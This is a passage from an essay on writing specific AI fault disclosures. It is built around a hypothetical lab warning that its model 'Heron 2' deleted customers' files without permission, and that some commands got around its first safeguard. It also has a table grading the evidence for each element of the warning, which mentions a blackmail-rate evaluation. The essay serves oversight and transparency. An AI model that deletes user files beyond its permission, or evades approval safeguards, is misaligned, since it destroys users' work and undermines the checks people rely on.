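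> From March to May 2026, Heron 2 sometimes deleted files in our coding product without the user's permission. We checked 52,000 real customer sessions, chosen at random from those in which the model could delete files, and found this in 41, or about 8 in 10,000. On June 4 we began asking users to approve every deletion. In 50,000 sessions chosen the same way in July, we found 6 cases. We are withholding the commands that got around our first safeguard because other products still use it. An outside security firm, which we paid, saw those commands and reread 5,000 of the spring sessions in which we had found nothing. It found two deletions we had missed.

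The second version is about four times as long, but a customer could use it to decide whether to make more backups. The outside check found two missed cases in 5,000 sessions, which suggests about 21 in all the spring sessions the lab had counted as clean. The true rate may therefore have been closer to 12 in 10,000 than 8, although two cases are too few for a precise figure.

The evidence for the seven elements of this warning varies a lot:

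| Element | In the example | Supporting evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Heron 2 | Companies named in the face analysis audit narrowed their error gaps | Fairly weak: three companies, with no earlier figures for the others |
| Rate and denominator | 41 of 52,000 sessions | Hope and colleagues found larger price moves after more specific risk factors, especially those with sums and dates; IBM's two error rates show why the denominator matters | Moderate for figures, though the effect was small; a single example for denominators |
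| Setting | Real customers' sessions | Anthropic's 96% blackmail rate came from an invented company | Weak: the logic is clear, but nobody has tested whether readers of lab reports understand more |
| Whether it has happened | Past tense, with dates | The Ninth Circuit let suits proceed against Facebook and Alphabet over risks they had allegedly presented as hypothetical | Fairly strong on legal risk for listed companies; untested on readers |
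| What changed | Approval for deletions, then 6 cases in 50,000 | Companies that described precautions against cyberattacks had fewer reported breaches | Moderate: the companies may have differed in other ways |
| What is withheld | Certain commands, and why | In economic theory, readers can only judge silence if they know that something is missing | Weak: mostly theory |
| Who checked | A paid firm, and what it saw | Inspectors' records were behind the mining reform; METR's findings conflicted with part of OpenAI's account | Moderate: nobody has compared checked and unchecked lab reports |

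A specific account of a fix can reassure readers even if the fix failed, so the July figure in the example matters more than the description of the new approval step.

A lab's lawyers would probably prefer the vague version, because courts have often tolerated vague warnings and a customer who lost files could use the 41 documented cases in a lawsuit. The lab would have to decide whether the trust it gained was worth the legal risk, unless a law required it and all its competitors to publish the details.

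For some faults, a lab can't give a meaningful rate, either because it hasn't counted them or because they concern a catastrophe that has never happened. If it hasn't counted them, it could say so and give a date by which it will. If the catastrophe has never happened, it could report what tests it ran, what result would have changed its conclusion, and whether an outsider agreed with its reasoning.
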